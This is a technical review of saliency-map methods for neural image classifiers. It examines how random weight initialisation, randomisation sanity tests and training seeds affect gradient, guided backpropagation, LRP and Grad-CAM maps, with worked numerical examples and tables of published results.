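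In a convolutional layer, neighbouring weights of a filter may be correlated. For a constant input, *Correlated Initialization for Correlated Data* (2020) compares independent weights with the extreme case where all the weights of a filter are equal. The expected size of the output falls exponentially faster with depth when the weights are independent. For filters of width 3, the typical size differs by a factor of √3 per layer, or 243 over ten layers. A filter with equal weights also blurs its input, and blurs the gradient in the backward pass, so we expect a smoother saliency map than with independent weights.

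The weights in a trained filter are correlated, unlike the independent random weights that replace them in the randomisation test. *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (2021) examined the 3 × 3 filters of a residual network trained ten times on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. By far the strongest correlations were between weights within the same filter. Replacing such filters with independent weights removes both what they detect and their smoothness, so some of the change in a saliency map could come from the loss of smoothness alone. An experimenter could check this by drawing random filters with the same spatial correlations as the trained ones, but no published randomisation test seems to have done so.

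Dependence between weights can remove the effect of the ReLUs. Balduzzi and colleagues designed a "looks linear" initialisation for networks that keep both ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). The next layer applies a random matrix W to the first and −W to the second, which gives W·ReLU(x) − W·ReLU(−x) = Wx. The network is exactly linear at the start of training, so its gradient is the same for every image. Each weight can have the same distribution as in an ordinary random network, but half of the weights are the negatives of the other half.

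A nonzero mean can have an equally large effect. The two-hidden-layer MLP that Adebayo and colleagues tested has 2,500 units in its first layer. If an experimenter drew all its weights uniformly between 0 and 1 and set the biases to zero, no weighted sum could be negative for pixel values between 0 and 1, so the ReLUs would change nothing. The gradient at each pixel would be a sum of 2,500 positive weights with nearly equal multipliers, and these sums would differ by only about 1% from pixel to pixel. The gradient map would therefore be almost flat, and gradient × input would almost exactly reproduce the input image. Weights with the same variance but a mean of zero would produce noise in the gradient map.

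### Tanh networks

With tanh, the scale of the weights can change the ranking of the inputs even without biases. Take f(x) = tanh(2cx₁) + tanh(cx₂) at x = (1, 1), where c scales the weights. At c = 0.1 the gradient is (0.19, 0.10), so the first input ranks higher. At c = 1 it is (0.14, 0.42), and the second ranks higher because the larger weights have pushed the first unit into the flat part of its curve.

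For a deep network, it's impractical to follow every unit individually. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, used mean-field theory, which treats the weighted sums in a wide random layer as normally distributed and tracks only their variance q. They drew independent normal weights with variance σ_w²/n, where n is the number of inputs per unit, and biases with variance σ_b². From one layer to the next, the variance changes as

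q_new = σ_w² · E[tanh²(√q · Z)] + σ_b²,

where Z is a standard normal variable and E is the average over it. It settles at a fixed value q*, often within about four layers. The gradient then depends on

χ = σ_w² · E[tanh′(√q* · Z)²].

The first factor is the contribution of the weights, and the second is the average squared slope of the tanh units. On average, each layer multiplies the squared length of a small disturbance by χ. Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017) state in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry* that L layers multiply the squared length of the gradient by χ^L on average. The gradient therefore vanishes with depth if χ is below 1, stays stable if χ is 1 and explodes if χ is above 1.

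*Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) tested this on random tanh networks with 240 layers of 300 units, using MNIST images. For values of σ_w² from 1 to 4, the gradients shrank or grew exponentially over many orders of magnitude, at rates that agreed well with the theory. These were gradients with respect to the weights, not the pixels, but both use the same backward signal.

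With zero biases, the dividing line for tanh is σ_w² = 1. We can therefore place the common schemes on either side of it, here for layers with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs per unit:

| Scheme | σ_w² | Gradient in a deep tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| standard deviation 0.01 | 0.10 | vanishes |
| Glorot | 1 | borderline |
| He | 2 | explodes |
| Glorot with PyTorch's tanh factor of 5/3 | 2.8 | explodes |

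The scale of the weights changes the ranking of pixels because it changes the slopes of the tanh units by different amounts. Scaling the whole gradient uniformly would leave the ranking the same. With a standard deviation of 0.01, the units' summed inputs soon become so small that almost every unit has a slope near 1, so the network is nearly linear and the gradient map hardly depends on the image. With the larger weights, many units saturate, and which ones do so varies from image to image. A randomisation test on a tanh network could therefore compare the trained map with two quite different kinds of random map, depending on the initialisation scheme. No published test seems to have compared the two kinds.

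For ReLU, χ = σ_w²/2. Pennington and colleagues show that the only stable choice is the He scheme, with σ_w² = 2 and zero biases. Without biases, the exact scaling result still applies when σ_w² is above or below 2, so the ranking stays the same.

They also compared independent normal weights with orthogonal weights of the same scale. Both give the same average squared stretching, but stretching varies more between directions with normal weights. In a ReLU network at the stable point, their formulas give a variance of 2L for the squared stretching factors with normal weights and L with orthogonal ones. The two schemes therefore differ even at the same scale, although it's unclear whether the difference would be visible in a single saliency map.

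### Gradients that resemble white noise

A gradient can lose its structure even when its size stays stable. Balduzzi and colleagues showed this in random ReLU networks with one input, one output and 200 units per hidden layer. They computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced input values between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient drifted gradually, like a random walk. With 24 layers, it jumped from one input value to the next and looked like white noise. They call such gradients "shattered".

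Balduzzi and colleagues derived how fast the gradients for two inputs lose their similarity with depth in a fully connected network with He-scaled weights. Suppose that in each layer half of the units are active for one input, half for the other, and a quarter for both. Then half of the units active for the first input are also active for the second, so after L layers the two inputs share a fraction 1/2^L of their active paths. The correlation between the two gradients equals this fraction, which is 0.125 after three layers and about 0.001 after ten. With batch normalisation, a quarter of the units are active for both inputs on average, as assumed. Without it, Balduzzi and colleagues found that more units are active for both as depth increases, so the gradients should lose their similarity more slowly.

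Skip connections slow the decay considerably. Without batch normalisation, the correlation in a residual network is (3/4)^L. With batch normalisation and a factor β that scales down the weighted path, it falls roughly as 1/(β√L). For 100 layers, the predicted correlation is 0.7 at β = 0.1 and 0.1 at β = 1. Balduzzi and colleagues also measured the gradients of convolutional networks with 2 to 50 layers on CIFAR-10 images. The structure shared between images disappeared quickly with depth in the plain networks but was still visible at 50 layers in the residual ones.

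Biases are essential to the one-input experiment because without them, a ReLU network with one input is two straight lines that meet at zero, and its gradient takes only two values, however many layers it has. The scale of the weights relative to the biases can therefore determine how much the gradient varies, even though multiplying all the weights by a common factor has no effect when the biases are zero.

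These results compare gradients for different inputs, not the scores of neighbouring pixels in one map. In a convolutional network the two are probably related, because neighbouring positions apply the same filters to slightly different patches of the image. If the backward signals for similar patches are uncorrelated, the gradient map will look speckled. Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training but analysed only untrained networks. If it does decrease, randomising a deep plain network replaces a fairly structured gradient with something close to noise, whatever the scale of the weights.

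## Why do some methods keep or lose their map whatever random weights are used?

When Adebayo and colleagues randomised their networks, guided backpropagation maps stayed almost the same, while gradient maps changed immediately. Later researchers attributed both results to how the backward pass is calculated, and others found that the test can be misleading. Most of their arguments depend on the random weights being independent and having a mean of zero, so they should hold for both normal and uniform weights, but several would fail if all the weights were positive.

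### Guided backpropagation rebuilds the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, began with a small random network. It has one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a fully connected output layer, and every weight comes independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation c. A filter w is active on an image patch y if the weighted sum w · y is positive. The active filters are therefore the ones that happen to point roughly the same way as the patch, and their average points exactly that way:

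average active filter = c · √(2/π) · y/‖y‖,

where ‖y‖ is the length of y. For a patch of two pixels (3, 4) and c = 1, the average is about (0.48, 0.64), which is the patch shrunk to a length of 0.8.

The backward pass adds up the active filters, each multiplied by its weight in the output layer. For the ordinary gradient, about half of these weights are positive and half negative, so the filters largely cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation sets the negative weights to zero. With only positive weights left, the sum is roughly a copy of the image patch, and the patches together reproduce the image. This happens for every class, because choosing another class only swaps one set of positive weights for another.

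The copy is imperfect because each patch y enters as y/‖y‖, so a faint patch counts as much as a bright one. Nie and colleagues recover the exact image only by assuming that all patches have the same length. They also need many filters, and estimate that on the order of 1,000 are enough to keep the error below 0.1 when each filter covers 3 × 3 pixels and three colour channels.

DeconvNet, an older method, also removes negative backward signals but ignores whether a unit was active in the forward pass. It therefore averages over all the filters and, in this small network, returns noise. With a max-pooling layer, DeconvNet rebuilds the image instead. Pooling sends the backward signal only to the largest activation in each window, which is nearly always positive, so DeconvNet selects the active filters. Pooling sometimes selects the wrong units, which may explain the odd textures in DeconvNet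 maps.

### Which steps need normal weights?

The joint distribution of independent normal weights with equal variance stays the same when the coordinates are rotated. Nie and colleagues use this to rotate the coordinates until the patch lies along one axis, where the average is easy to compute. Orthogonal initialisation has the same symmetry, but uniform weights do not. For a patch (2, 1), uniform weights between −1 and 1 give an average active filter whose entries are in the ratio 2.75 to 1 instead of 2 to 1, which exaggerates the contrast. If a patch has dozens of pixels and none dominates, the weighted sum is close to normal and the distortion almost vanishes.

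The extension to deep networks makes a weaker assumption, that the backward signal at the first layer is roughly normal with mean zero. Wide layers with uniform weights centred on zero also produce such a signal. The scale c only multiplies the result. In their experiments, Nie and colleagues drew the weights from a truncated normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1. Guided backpropagation still recovered the picture of a cat, even though this distribution lacks the exact symmetry.

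If the weights within a filter are correlated, as they are after training, the same calculation gives a smoothed copy of the patch instead of the patch. The mean of the output weights matters more. If an experimenter drew them uniformly between 0 and 1, guided backpropagation would have no negative signals to remove. In this small network, the ordinary gradient and guided backpropagation would then give identical results, and both would return the image. The claim that gradient maps turn to noise therefore depends on the output weights being centred on zero.

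### What guided backpropagation does depend on

The result also requires filters that each cover only a small patch of the image. In experiments by Nie and colleagues, a convolutional network with 256 filters of 7 × 7 pixels gave a clear picture. A fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units gave noise, because each unit received all 150,528 input values. Even with 70,000 hidden units and an image reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, the picture was worse than that of a convolutional network with 64 filters.

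Trained weights do affect the map. Guided backpropagation reproduced every fine detail of the picture when VGG-16, a plain network of 16 weight layers, had random weights, but only some patches when it was trained. This is because trained filters don't respond to patches that contain none of the patterns they detect. Nie and colleagues then loaded the trained weights up to a certain layer and left the later layers random. Leaving the fully connected layers at the top random made almost no difference, but the background reappeared as they left more of the convolutional layers random.

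A cascade from the output downwards therefore starts with the layers that matter least to guided backpropagation. This also helps to interpret the bug in the 2018 experiments. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) confirmed that the bug had kept the maps of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM identical even when the early layers were randomised. In its corrected version of the experiments, the guided backpropagation map still stays the same when only the last layer is random. The method still fails the test, but "no change at all" was too strong a description.

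### One random filter can find edges

Adebayo and colleagues had offered a simpler explanation for why maps from random networks can look meaningful. They analysed a network with a single convolutional layer that applies ReLU and sums the results, and found that its saliency maps mostly capture edges.

A row of pixels shows why. Suppose the filter has the weights (0.3, −0.5, 0.4), and the pixels are 0.2 on the dark side of an edge and 1 on the bright side. Away from the edge, each weighted sum is 0.2 times the pixel value, which is positive, so every unit is active. Each pixel feeds three active units, and its gradient is 0.3 − 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.2. For the unit centred on the first bright pixel, the weighted sum is 0.06 − 0.5 + 0.4 = −0.04, so this unit is off. Removing its contribution changes the gradient of three pixels:

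| Pixel value | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

The gradient is constant in the uniform regions and jumps at the edge, even without training, because the edge changes which units are active. Multiplying the filter by any positive number leaves the pattern the same, and drawing its weights from a uniform distribution would work as well as drawing them from a normal one. The filter needs weights of both signs, because otherwise no unit would switch off at the edge. A large bias can also hide the edge by keeping every unit on or every unit off.

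Real networks have many filters, and their output weights have mixed signs, so the edges that different filters detect partly cancel in the gradient. The example therefore doesn't contradict the finding that gradient maps of deep random networks look like noise.

### Rules that multiply non-negative matrices

Several LRP variants keep their maps for a different reason. The z⁺ rule divides a unit's relevance among the units below that contributed positively to it, in proportion to their contributions, and ignores negative contributions. Sixt and colleagues write this as multiplication by a matrix for each layer that has no negative entries. Each column describes how one upper unit divides its relevance.

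Take two units per layer and the matrix

Z = [0.8 0.4; 0.2 0.6],

where the semicolon separates the rows. The first upper unit sends 80% of its relevance to the first lower unit and 20% to the second. The second upper unit sends 40% and 60%. Two classes might start from opposite allocations, with all the relevance on the first unit or all of it on the second:

| Layers passed | Relevance starts on the first unit | Relevance starts on the second unit |
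|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.80, 0.20) | (0.40, 0.60) |
| 2 | (0.72, 0.28) | (0.56, 0.44) |
| 3 | (0.69, 0.31) | (0.62, 0.38) |
| 10 | (0.67, 0.33) | (0.67, 0.33) |

Each layer shrinks the difference to 40% of its previous size. After ten layers, the map no longer shows where the relevance started. Real layers have different matrices, but their product still approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. The layers nearest the input determine that vector, so the upper layers can change only its size or sign, and experimenters usually remove differences in size by normalising the map.

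A matrix with a negative entry does not always pull different vectors toward the same direction. The matrix [1 −1; 1 1] sends (1, 0) to (1, 1) and (0, 1) to (−1, 1), which are still perpendicular. Multiplying again gives (0, 2) and (−2, 0), also perpendicular. The ordinary gradient is a product of such matrices, so the choice of class can still affect its direction at the input.

The theorem by Sixt and colleagues requires the sequence of matrices to approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are perpendicular. Two units that share no inputs have perpendicular columns, so convergence can remain local in convolutional layers with little overlap between patches.

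### Which variants converge?

Sixt and colleagues measured the convergence directly. They replaced the relevance at an upper layer with two random vectors, passed both back to the input and computed the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. They used 200 images and five random vectors per image, on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and on a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. All the methods they tested except DeepLIFT and the basic LRP rule reached a similarity of at least 0.99, though one LRP setting converged somewhat less on VGG-16.

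| Method | Convergence to one direction |
|---|---|
| LRP-α1β0, Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation Backprop (all use the z⁺ rule) | yes, by the theorem and in the experiments |
| LRP-α2β1 | yes, in the experiments |
| LRP-α5β4 | weaker on VGG-16, considerable on ResNet-50 |
| Composite LRP (basic rule in dense layers, αβ rule in convolutions) | only in the convolutions, but these are enough on ResNet-50 |
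| PatternNet, PatternAttribution | yes, mainly in the experiments |
| Basic LRP rule (ε-LRP with ε = 0) | no |
| DeepLIFT | no |

In these names, α is the weight on positive contributions and β the weight on negative ones. PatternNet and PatternAttribution replace or modify the network's weights using estimates of the signal in the data.

The practical effect is large. When VGG-16 was given a picture of a cat and a dog, the LRP-α1β0 maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical. When Sixt and colleagues randomised VGG-16 from the output downwards, the converging methods kept an SSIM close to 1 even after some convolutional layers were random. Gupta and Arora found that LRP still showed the structure of a bird after they randomised several blocks of a VGG network. Their competitive version of LRP, in which the classes compete for each pixel, removed much of that structure.

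DeepLIFT also handles positive and negative contributions separately, but they can mix at each linear layer. A negative signal that passes through a negative weight can add to the positive part. The combined matrices therefore keep their negative entries, and the theorem doesn't apply. To check this, Sixt and colleagues removed the exchange between the two parts, and the modified DeepLIFT converged. The basic LRP rule doesn't converge because it equals gradient × input in the networks they tested.

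None of this depends on the weights being normally distributed. The z⁺ rule divides each contribution by the total, so the scale of the weights cancels exactly if there are no biases. The distribution can affect the speed of convergence. If each unit received nearly all its input from a single, different unit below, the columns would be almost perpendicular and convergence would be slow, but normal and uniform weights spread the contributions widely. During a cascade, the map also depends mostly on the layers that still have their trained weights, so the choice of replacement weights hardly matters until the last steps.

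If all the weights were positive, however, the methods that otherwise avoid convergence would no longer do so, because the gradient would also be a product of non-negative matrices. An experimenter could then wrongly conclude that gradient maps ignore the upper layers of trained networks.

### Noise scores well

So far a map that survives randomisation has counted against the method, but Binder and colleagues argue that a low similarity score isn't necessarily to a method's credit either. They prove that, among pairs of maps whose covariance is not negative, expected SSIM and Spearman rank correlation are lowest when the covariance is zero, so a method that produced fresh noise each time would get the best score.

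Noise also distorts comparisons between useful methods. Suppose a method's map is a pattern that randomisation leaves unchanged, plus noise drawn independently for each map. If the pattern and the noise have equal variance, the maps before and after randomisation have a correlation of 0.5. If the noise has nine times the variance of the pattern, the correlation is 0.1. The noisier method looks much more sensitive to the weights, although the pattern stays the same in both cases.

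Changing the measure doesn't solve the problem. Binder and colleagues also used the mean squared difference between maps, after dividing each map by its root mean square. On this measure, identical maps score 0 and unrelated maps with a mean of zero score 2. In their experiments, the gradient and integrated gradients scored close to 2, as noise would. This could mean either that these maps changed completely or that they were very noisy to begin with.

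Gradients of deep ReLU networks can resemble noise even when their scale is stable. If the trained network's map is mostly noise, its correlation with the new map will be low however the replacement weights are initialised.

The finding bears on an early reply to the 2018 paper. According to Binder and colleagues, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) pointed out that integrated gradients passes if the experimenter compares signed scores instead of absolute ones. The objection is fair because the sign carries meaning, but noise would also pass that comparison.

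### Random upper layers keep some of the pattern

A correct map may also have to stay partly the same. When a cascade randomises layers from the output downwards, the lower layers keep their trained weights for most of the test. If they don't respond to a certain pixel, no later layer can respond to it either, so a correct map gives that pixel a score near zero before and after randomisation, whatever the replacement weights.

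Binder and colleagues kept VGG-16 intact up to layer 12 and randomised the remaining layers with five seeds. In the LRP maps, the surface of a lake and an area of grass were irrelevant both before and after randomisation, while the outline of a fish and the features of a face still stood out.

They also show that strong activations are likely to remain important. Suppose 100 units have activations of 10 and 900 units have activations of 1, and an upper unit adds them up with independent normal weights of mean zero. The sum over the strong units has a standard deviation proportional to √(100 × 10²) = 100, and the sum over the weak ones to √900 = 30. If the strong units make a positive contribution, the chance that the weak ones contribute even more is

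½ − (1/π) · arctan(100/30) ≈ 0.09.

So the parts of the image that activated the trained layers strongly will usually still dominate the output, even though the output is now meaningless. For gradient × input and some LRP rules, larger positive contributions to a unit also lead to larger scores in the map. Binder and colleagues prove this step only for a single upper unit, so the evidence for a whole network comes from the experiments.

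The scale of the weights cancels in the formula, and the sums over hundreds of units would be close to normal for uniform weights too. With weights between 0 and 1, the contributions could not cancel each other out, so the result would depend on total activation. That total is 1,000 for the strong units and 900 for the weak ones, so the strong units would still usually win. If there were 1,500 weak units, the weak ones would almost always win, whereas with weights centred on zero the strong units would keep their advantage.

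### A disagreement with occlusion tests

Binder and colleagues studied this because two kinds of test had given conflicting results. They compared gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and several LRP variants on three ImageNet classifiers (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0), and averaged the results over 1,000 images.

The randomisation test reset the layers with the He scheme, starting from the fully connected output layer and moving block by block through ResNet-50 and in larger steps through DenseNet-121. It compared the maps by SSIM and by mean squared difference. The occlusion test took the 30 patches with the highest scores in each map and replaced them one after another with blurred copies of themselves. If a map has found the important regions, the class probability should fall quickly. This test used patches of 8 and 15 pixels.

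Guided backpropagation did poorly on the randomisation test compared with the three gradient-based methods, but it and several LRP variants clearly beat those methods on the occlusion test. Binder and colleagues plot the scores as curves and give no table of values, so the exact size of the gap is hard to state.

Binder and colleagues conclude that the randomisation test can show whether a map responds to the weights at all, but that it should not be used to rank the methods that pass. This seems right, but the occlusion test favours maps that highlight texture and outlines, as guided backpropagation tends to do. Blurring destroys these features, so any classifier that relies on them will lose confidence. A map can therefore do well on this test without distinguishing between classes. They also call occlusion an imperfect criterion, because it gives the network partly implausible images.

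They also estimated how often weak activations overtake strong ones in practice by comparing the top 5 to 15% of activations in each layer with the bottom 10 to 50%. The probabilities were low. In most layers of ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, at least 30% of the activations were exactly zero, so they can't contribute to the next layer whatever the weights are.

### Two revised tests

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024), Hedström, Weber and colleagues tried to repair the test with two changes they had introduced in a workshop paper, *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023).

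The smooth version of the test reduces noise in the maps before comparing them. As in SmoothGrad, it averages the maps of 50 noisy copies of the image, for both the trained and the randomised network. Hedström and colleagues randomised the layers from the input upwards, so that the strong activations of the trained lower layers disappeared first. They tested seven methods on VGG-16 and ResNet-18 with ImageNet images.

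Averaging strongly raised the SSIM scores of the gradient-based methods but hardly changed those of guided backpropagation and LRP with the z⁺ rule. The gradient-based methods therefore lost some of their advantage, which is consistent with the criticism by Binder and colleagues. However, the largest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so the noise that averaging can remove explains only a small part of the gap. Using more than 50 copies made little further difference.

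The efficient version drops the comparison between maps. It sorts the scores of each map into bins and computes the entropy of the resulting histogram, which is low if most scores fall into a few bins and high if they spread evenly. The result is the relative increase in entropy from the trained network to the fully random one:

(entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before.

A map that rises from 2.0 to 2.5 scores 0.25. A positive score is supposed to be good, because a random network contains less information to explain, so its map should be more disordered.

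Hedström and colleagues applied this version to ten methods, using VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on ImageNet and a small convolutional network, LeNet, on MNIST and Fashion MNIST. None of the methods produced maps as disordered as a purely random map, and no method was best on all the tasks.

The efficient test also has a weakness, which is that a method could score well by copying its input. Guided backpropagation returns selected patches of the picture for a trained VGG-16 and the whole picture for one with random weights. The whole picture probably has a more varied histogram, so the entropy could rise and improve the method's score.

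Both versions should give similar results for normal and uniform weights of equal variance. In a plain ReLU network without biases, changing the scale of the weights multiplies all the scores by the same factor, so the histogram keeps its shape. Scale matters more to the reasoning behind the efficient test, which Hedström and colleagues base on the random network's class probabilities having higher entropy than the trained network's. Very small weights make all classes almost equally probable, which puts this entropy near its maximum, but very large weights can make a random network put nearly all the probability on one class, and the entropy can then be lower than after training.

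### The task and the type of data

The images and the task also influence the result. According to Binder and colleagues, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some methods seem to fail because of the chosen task, not because they ignore the weights.

The digit is the only object in an MNIST image, so a trained network has to use it and a random network can respond only to it. A correct map would highlight the digit for both. If the image also contained a second object that the trained network had learned to ignore, a correct map would leave that object out before randomisation and might include it afterwards. The same method could therefore fail the randomisation test on MNIST and pass it on images with two objects. Changing the distribution of the random weights would not help on MNIST, because the similarity between the maps comes from the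 image.

According to Binder and colleagues, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2021) studied image and text classification and found that the same saliency method can perform very differently when the model and the task change. One likely reason is that text models convert words into vectors of learned numbers rather than receiving an array of brightness values, so multiplying by the input doesn't imprint a visible shape on the map. If an experimenter also randomises those vectors, the input itself changes, and the distribution of the new vectors directly affects the gradient × input scores.

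The architecture can matter within a single type of data too. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* tests a smoothed form of guided backpropagation on several detectors, to find which pixels determine the edges of the box around a person. The method fails the randomisation test for these box coordinates on one detector, Faster R-CNN. A result for guided backpropagation on one network may therefore not hold for another.

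### Networks without ReLU

Almost all the evidence so far comes from ReLU networks. EfficientNet-B0, the third network tested by Binder and colleagues, is an exception because it uses SiLU, which they call Swish. They randomised its fully connected layer and then worked down through 17 depthwise convolutions, which filter each channel separately. They used the same images, He scheme and similarity measures as for the other two networks.

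Binder and colleagues draw the same conclusion for all three networks, including EfficientNet-B0, where the randomisation test and the occlusion test also favour different methods. This suggests that the disagreement is not limited to networks with ReLU. It doesn't isolate the effect of the activation function, because EfficientNet-B0 differs from the other two networks in many other ways, and nobody has published the same comparison for a version of it with ReLU.

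The guided backpropagation result needs particular care because the method is defined for ReLU units, and Binder and colleagues don't explain how they applied it to SiLU. Software that changes only the backward pass of ReLU units would have no effect on this network, so the map labelled guided backpropagation would be the ordinary gradient.

The measured activations differ more clearly between SiLU and ReLU networks. SiLU units rarely output exactly zero, and their outputs can be as low as about −0.28. In four early layers of EfficientNet-B0, which uses SiLU, all the measured values were zero or negative. From layer 11 onwards, at least 20% were zero or negative, compared with at least 30% in most layers of the ReLU networks. An inactive SiLU unit still passes a small signal to the layers above it, whereas an inactive ReLU unit passes none, whatever random weights those layers have.

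The argument about strong and weak activations also applies to SiLU, with a small change. Binder and colleagues state it for non-negative activations, but when weights are centred on zero, only the squares of the activations matter, so −0.2 counts the same as 0.2. They also estimated low probabilities of overtaking for EfficientNet-B0. The step from contributions to scores is less certain. Their proof for Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over all combinations of the other features, requires an activation function that never decreases, but SiLU decreases for inputs below about −1.3.

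The more recent *Disentangling Visual Transformers* applies cascading randomisation to HiT, an image transformer whose predictions can be divided among image patches. Such transformers usually use GELU, so this is probably a second case without ReLU. The maps changed greatly once all the blocks were random. Their absolute rank correlation with the original maps was low, and the Pearson correlation, which uses the scores rather than their order, was somewhat higher.

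The paper takes the low similarity as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses. *One Wave To Explain Them All* draws much the same conclusion about its own method on a ResNet-18, where the correlation also fell as more layers were randomised. Given the work of Binder and colleagues, that inference is too strong, because a noisy map would have produced the same fall. Both results rule out a map that ignores the weights. Repeating the tests with averaged maps, as in the smooth test, would show how much of the drop was due to noise.

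## Do networks trained from different initial weights get different saliency maps?

The randomisation test compares a trained network with one that has lost what it learned. A saliency map can pass that test and still depend on the network's random starting weights. A second network, trained on the same data to the same accuracy but from different starting weights, may get a different map. For most methods the differences are large, and sometimes they would change what a person concludes from the map.

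### Thirty networks for each architecture

The most detailed measurements come from Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand, in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps* (2023). They trained 30 networks each of VGG19, ResNet18 and ResNet101 from different random initial weights, using images from CIFAR-10 and from Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes with images reduced to 128 × 128 pixels. The 30 ResNet18 networks used He initialisation and reached validation accuracies between 87.4% and 89.1%, so accuracy gave little reason to prefer one over another.

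For each image, they computed the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of every pixel's score over the 30 maps. Their signal-to-noise ratio is

‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares over all pixels. If half of the networks score two pixels as (3, 1) and the other half as (1, −1), the mean is (2, 0), the standard deviations are (1, 1), and the ratio is 2/√2 = 1.41. Below 1, the networks' disagreement is larger than what they have in common.

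Two of the methods, LIME and SHAP, work by altering the input. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of an image, and SHAP estimates Shapley values. SmoothGrad here averaged integrated gradients maps rather than plain gradients.

| Method | CIFAR-10: VGG19 | ResNet18 | ResNet101 | Imagenette: VGG19 | ResNet18 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
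| Integrated gradients | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| SHAP | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| LIME | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Grad-CAM, last layers | 0.82 | 1.59 | 1.37 | 1.37 | 2.36 | 3.17 |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 0.61 | 1.11 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 1.17 | 1.25 |

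Only Grad-CAM exceeded 1. (On Imagenette, VGG19 had softplus units instead of ReLU, so that column differs in more than the architecture.)

The ratio r also roughly indicates how similar two networks' maps are. If the networks deviate from the mean map independently, the cosine similarity between two of their maps is about r²/(1 + r²). For ResNet18 on Imagenette, that is 0.26 for the gradient, 0.13 for SHAP and 0.85 for Grad-CAM at the last layers. In one picture of a golf ball, a single network's gradient highlighted an area that hardly overlapped with the one highlighted in the mean map. Woerl and colleagues picked such pictures by hand for their variability, but the ratios in the table are averages over the validation images or a sample of them.

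The comparison between methods is not quite fair, however, because Grad-CAM maps normally have no negative scores, so their mean is positive even if the maps are unrelated. Independent uniform noise between 0 and 1 would get a ratio of 1.73. Noise centred on zero would get only about 0.18 with 30 networks, which is above zero because 30 random scores rarely cancel exactly. Some of Grad-CAM's lead may therefore come from its lack of negative scores, and SHAP's lowest value, 0.25, is not far above the value for zero-centred noise. As a check, Woerl and colleagues also compared the maps by structural similarity, but on only four images. The methods ranked much the same, with LIME somewhat worse.

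### How much comes from the initial weights?

The networks also received the training images in different random orders, and the paper uses "initialization noise" for the effects of both the initial weights and the image order. To separate the two, Woerl and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks that all started from the same weights. The ratio for the gradient rose from 0.694 to 0.830, and the highlighted areas still varied.

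We can roughly estimate how much of the variance comes from the starting weights. Let A be the variance due to the starting weights alone and B the remaining variance, both relative to ‖μ‖². With different starts, 1/(A + B) = 0.694². With a shared start, the part of the map specific to that start counts as signal, so (1 + A)/B = 0.830². This gives A ≈ 0.26 and B ≈ 1.82, so the starting weights alone account for only about an eighth of the variance. B includes any interaction between the start and the image order, so the estimate doesn't measure how much the maps would vary if only the starting weights changed.

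Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained 100 networks for each source of randomness: the initial weights, the order of the data, and dropout, which switches off random units during training. They compared maps only when two networks predicted the same class for the same input, and measured what fraction of the highest-scoring features the maps shared. They computed the maps with the gradient, integrated gradients, LRP and occlusion.

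On three tabular or other low-dimensional datasets, changing the initial weights generally reduced the overlap most. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the three sources differed less in their effect. Apicella and colleagues suggest that maps with more features may agree by accident more often, but two random top-10% selections share 10% of their features on average, however many features the maps have. They used fully connected networks for the tabular data and a ResNet-20 for the images, so the difference could come from the architecture.

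Woerl and colleagues trained 20 small convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST for every combination of depth and width. The ratio rose roughly with the square root of the width as the number of filters increased from 4 to 128, and it fell as the number of convolutional layers increased from one to four. Adding ReLU or max-pooling lowered it sharply. Shallow networks with neither had the highest ratios. Their training problem is convex or nearly so, so different initial weights lead to almost the same solution.

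### Other measures of disagreement

Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, used a classifier to compare maps. They gave a logistic regression the SHAP or integrated gradients scores from two networks and trained it to tell which network each map came from. They defined consistency as

1 − 2 · |accuracy − 0.5|,

averaged over pairs of networks. It is 1 if the classifier can only guess and 0 if it is always right.

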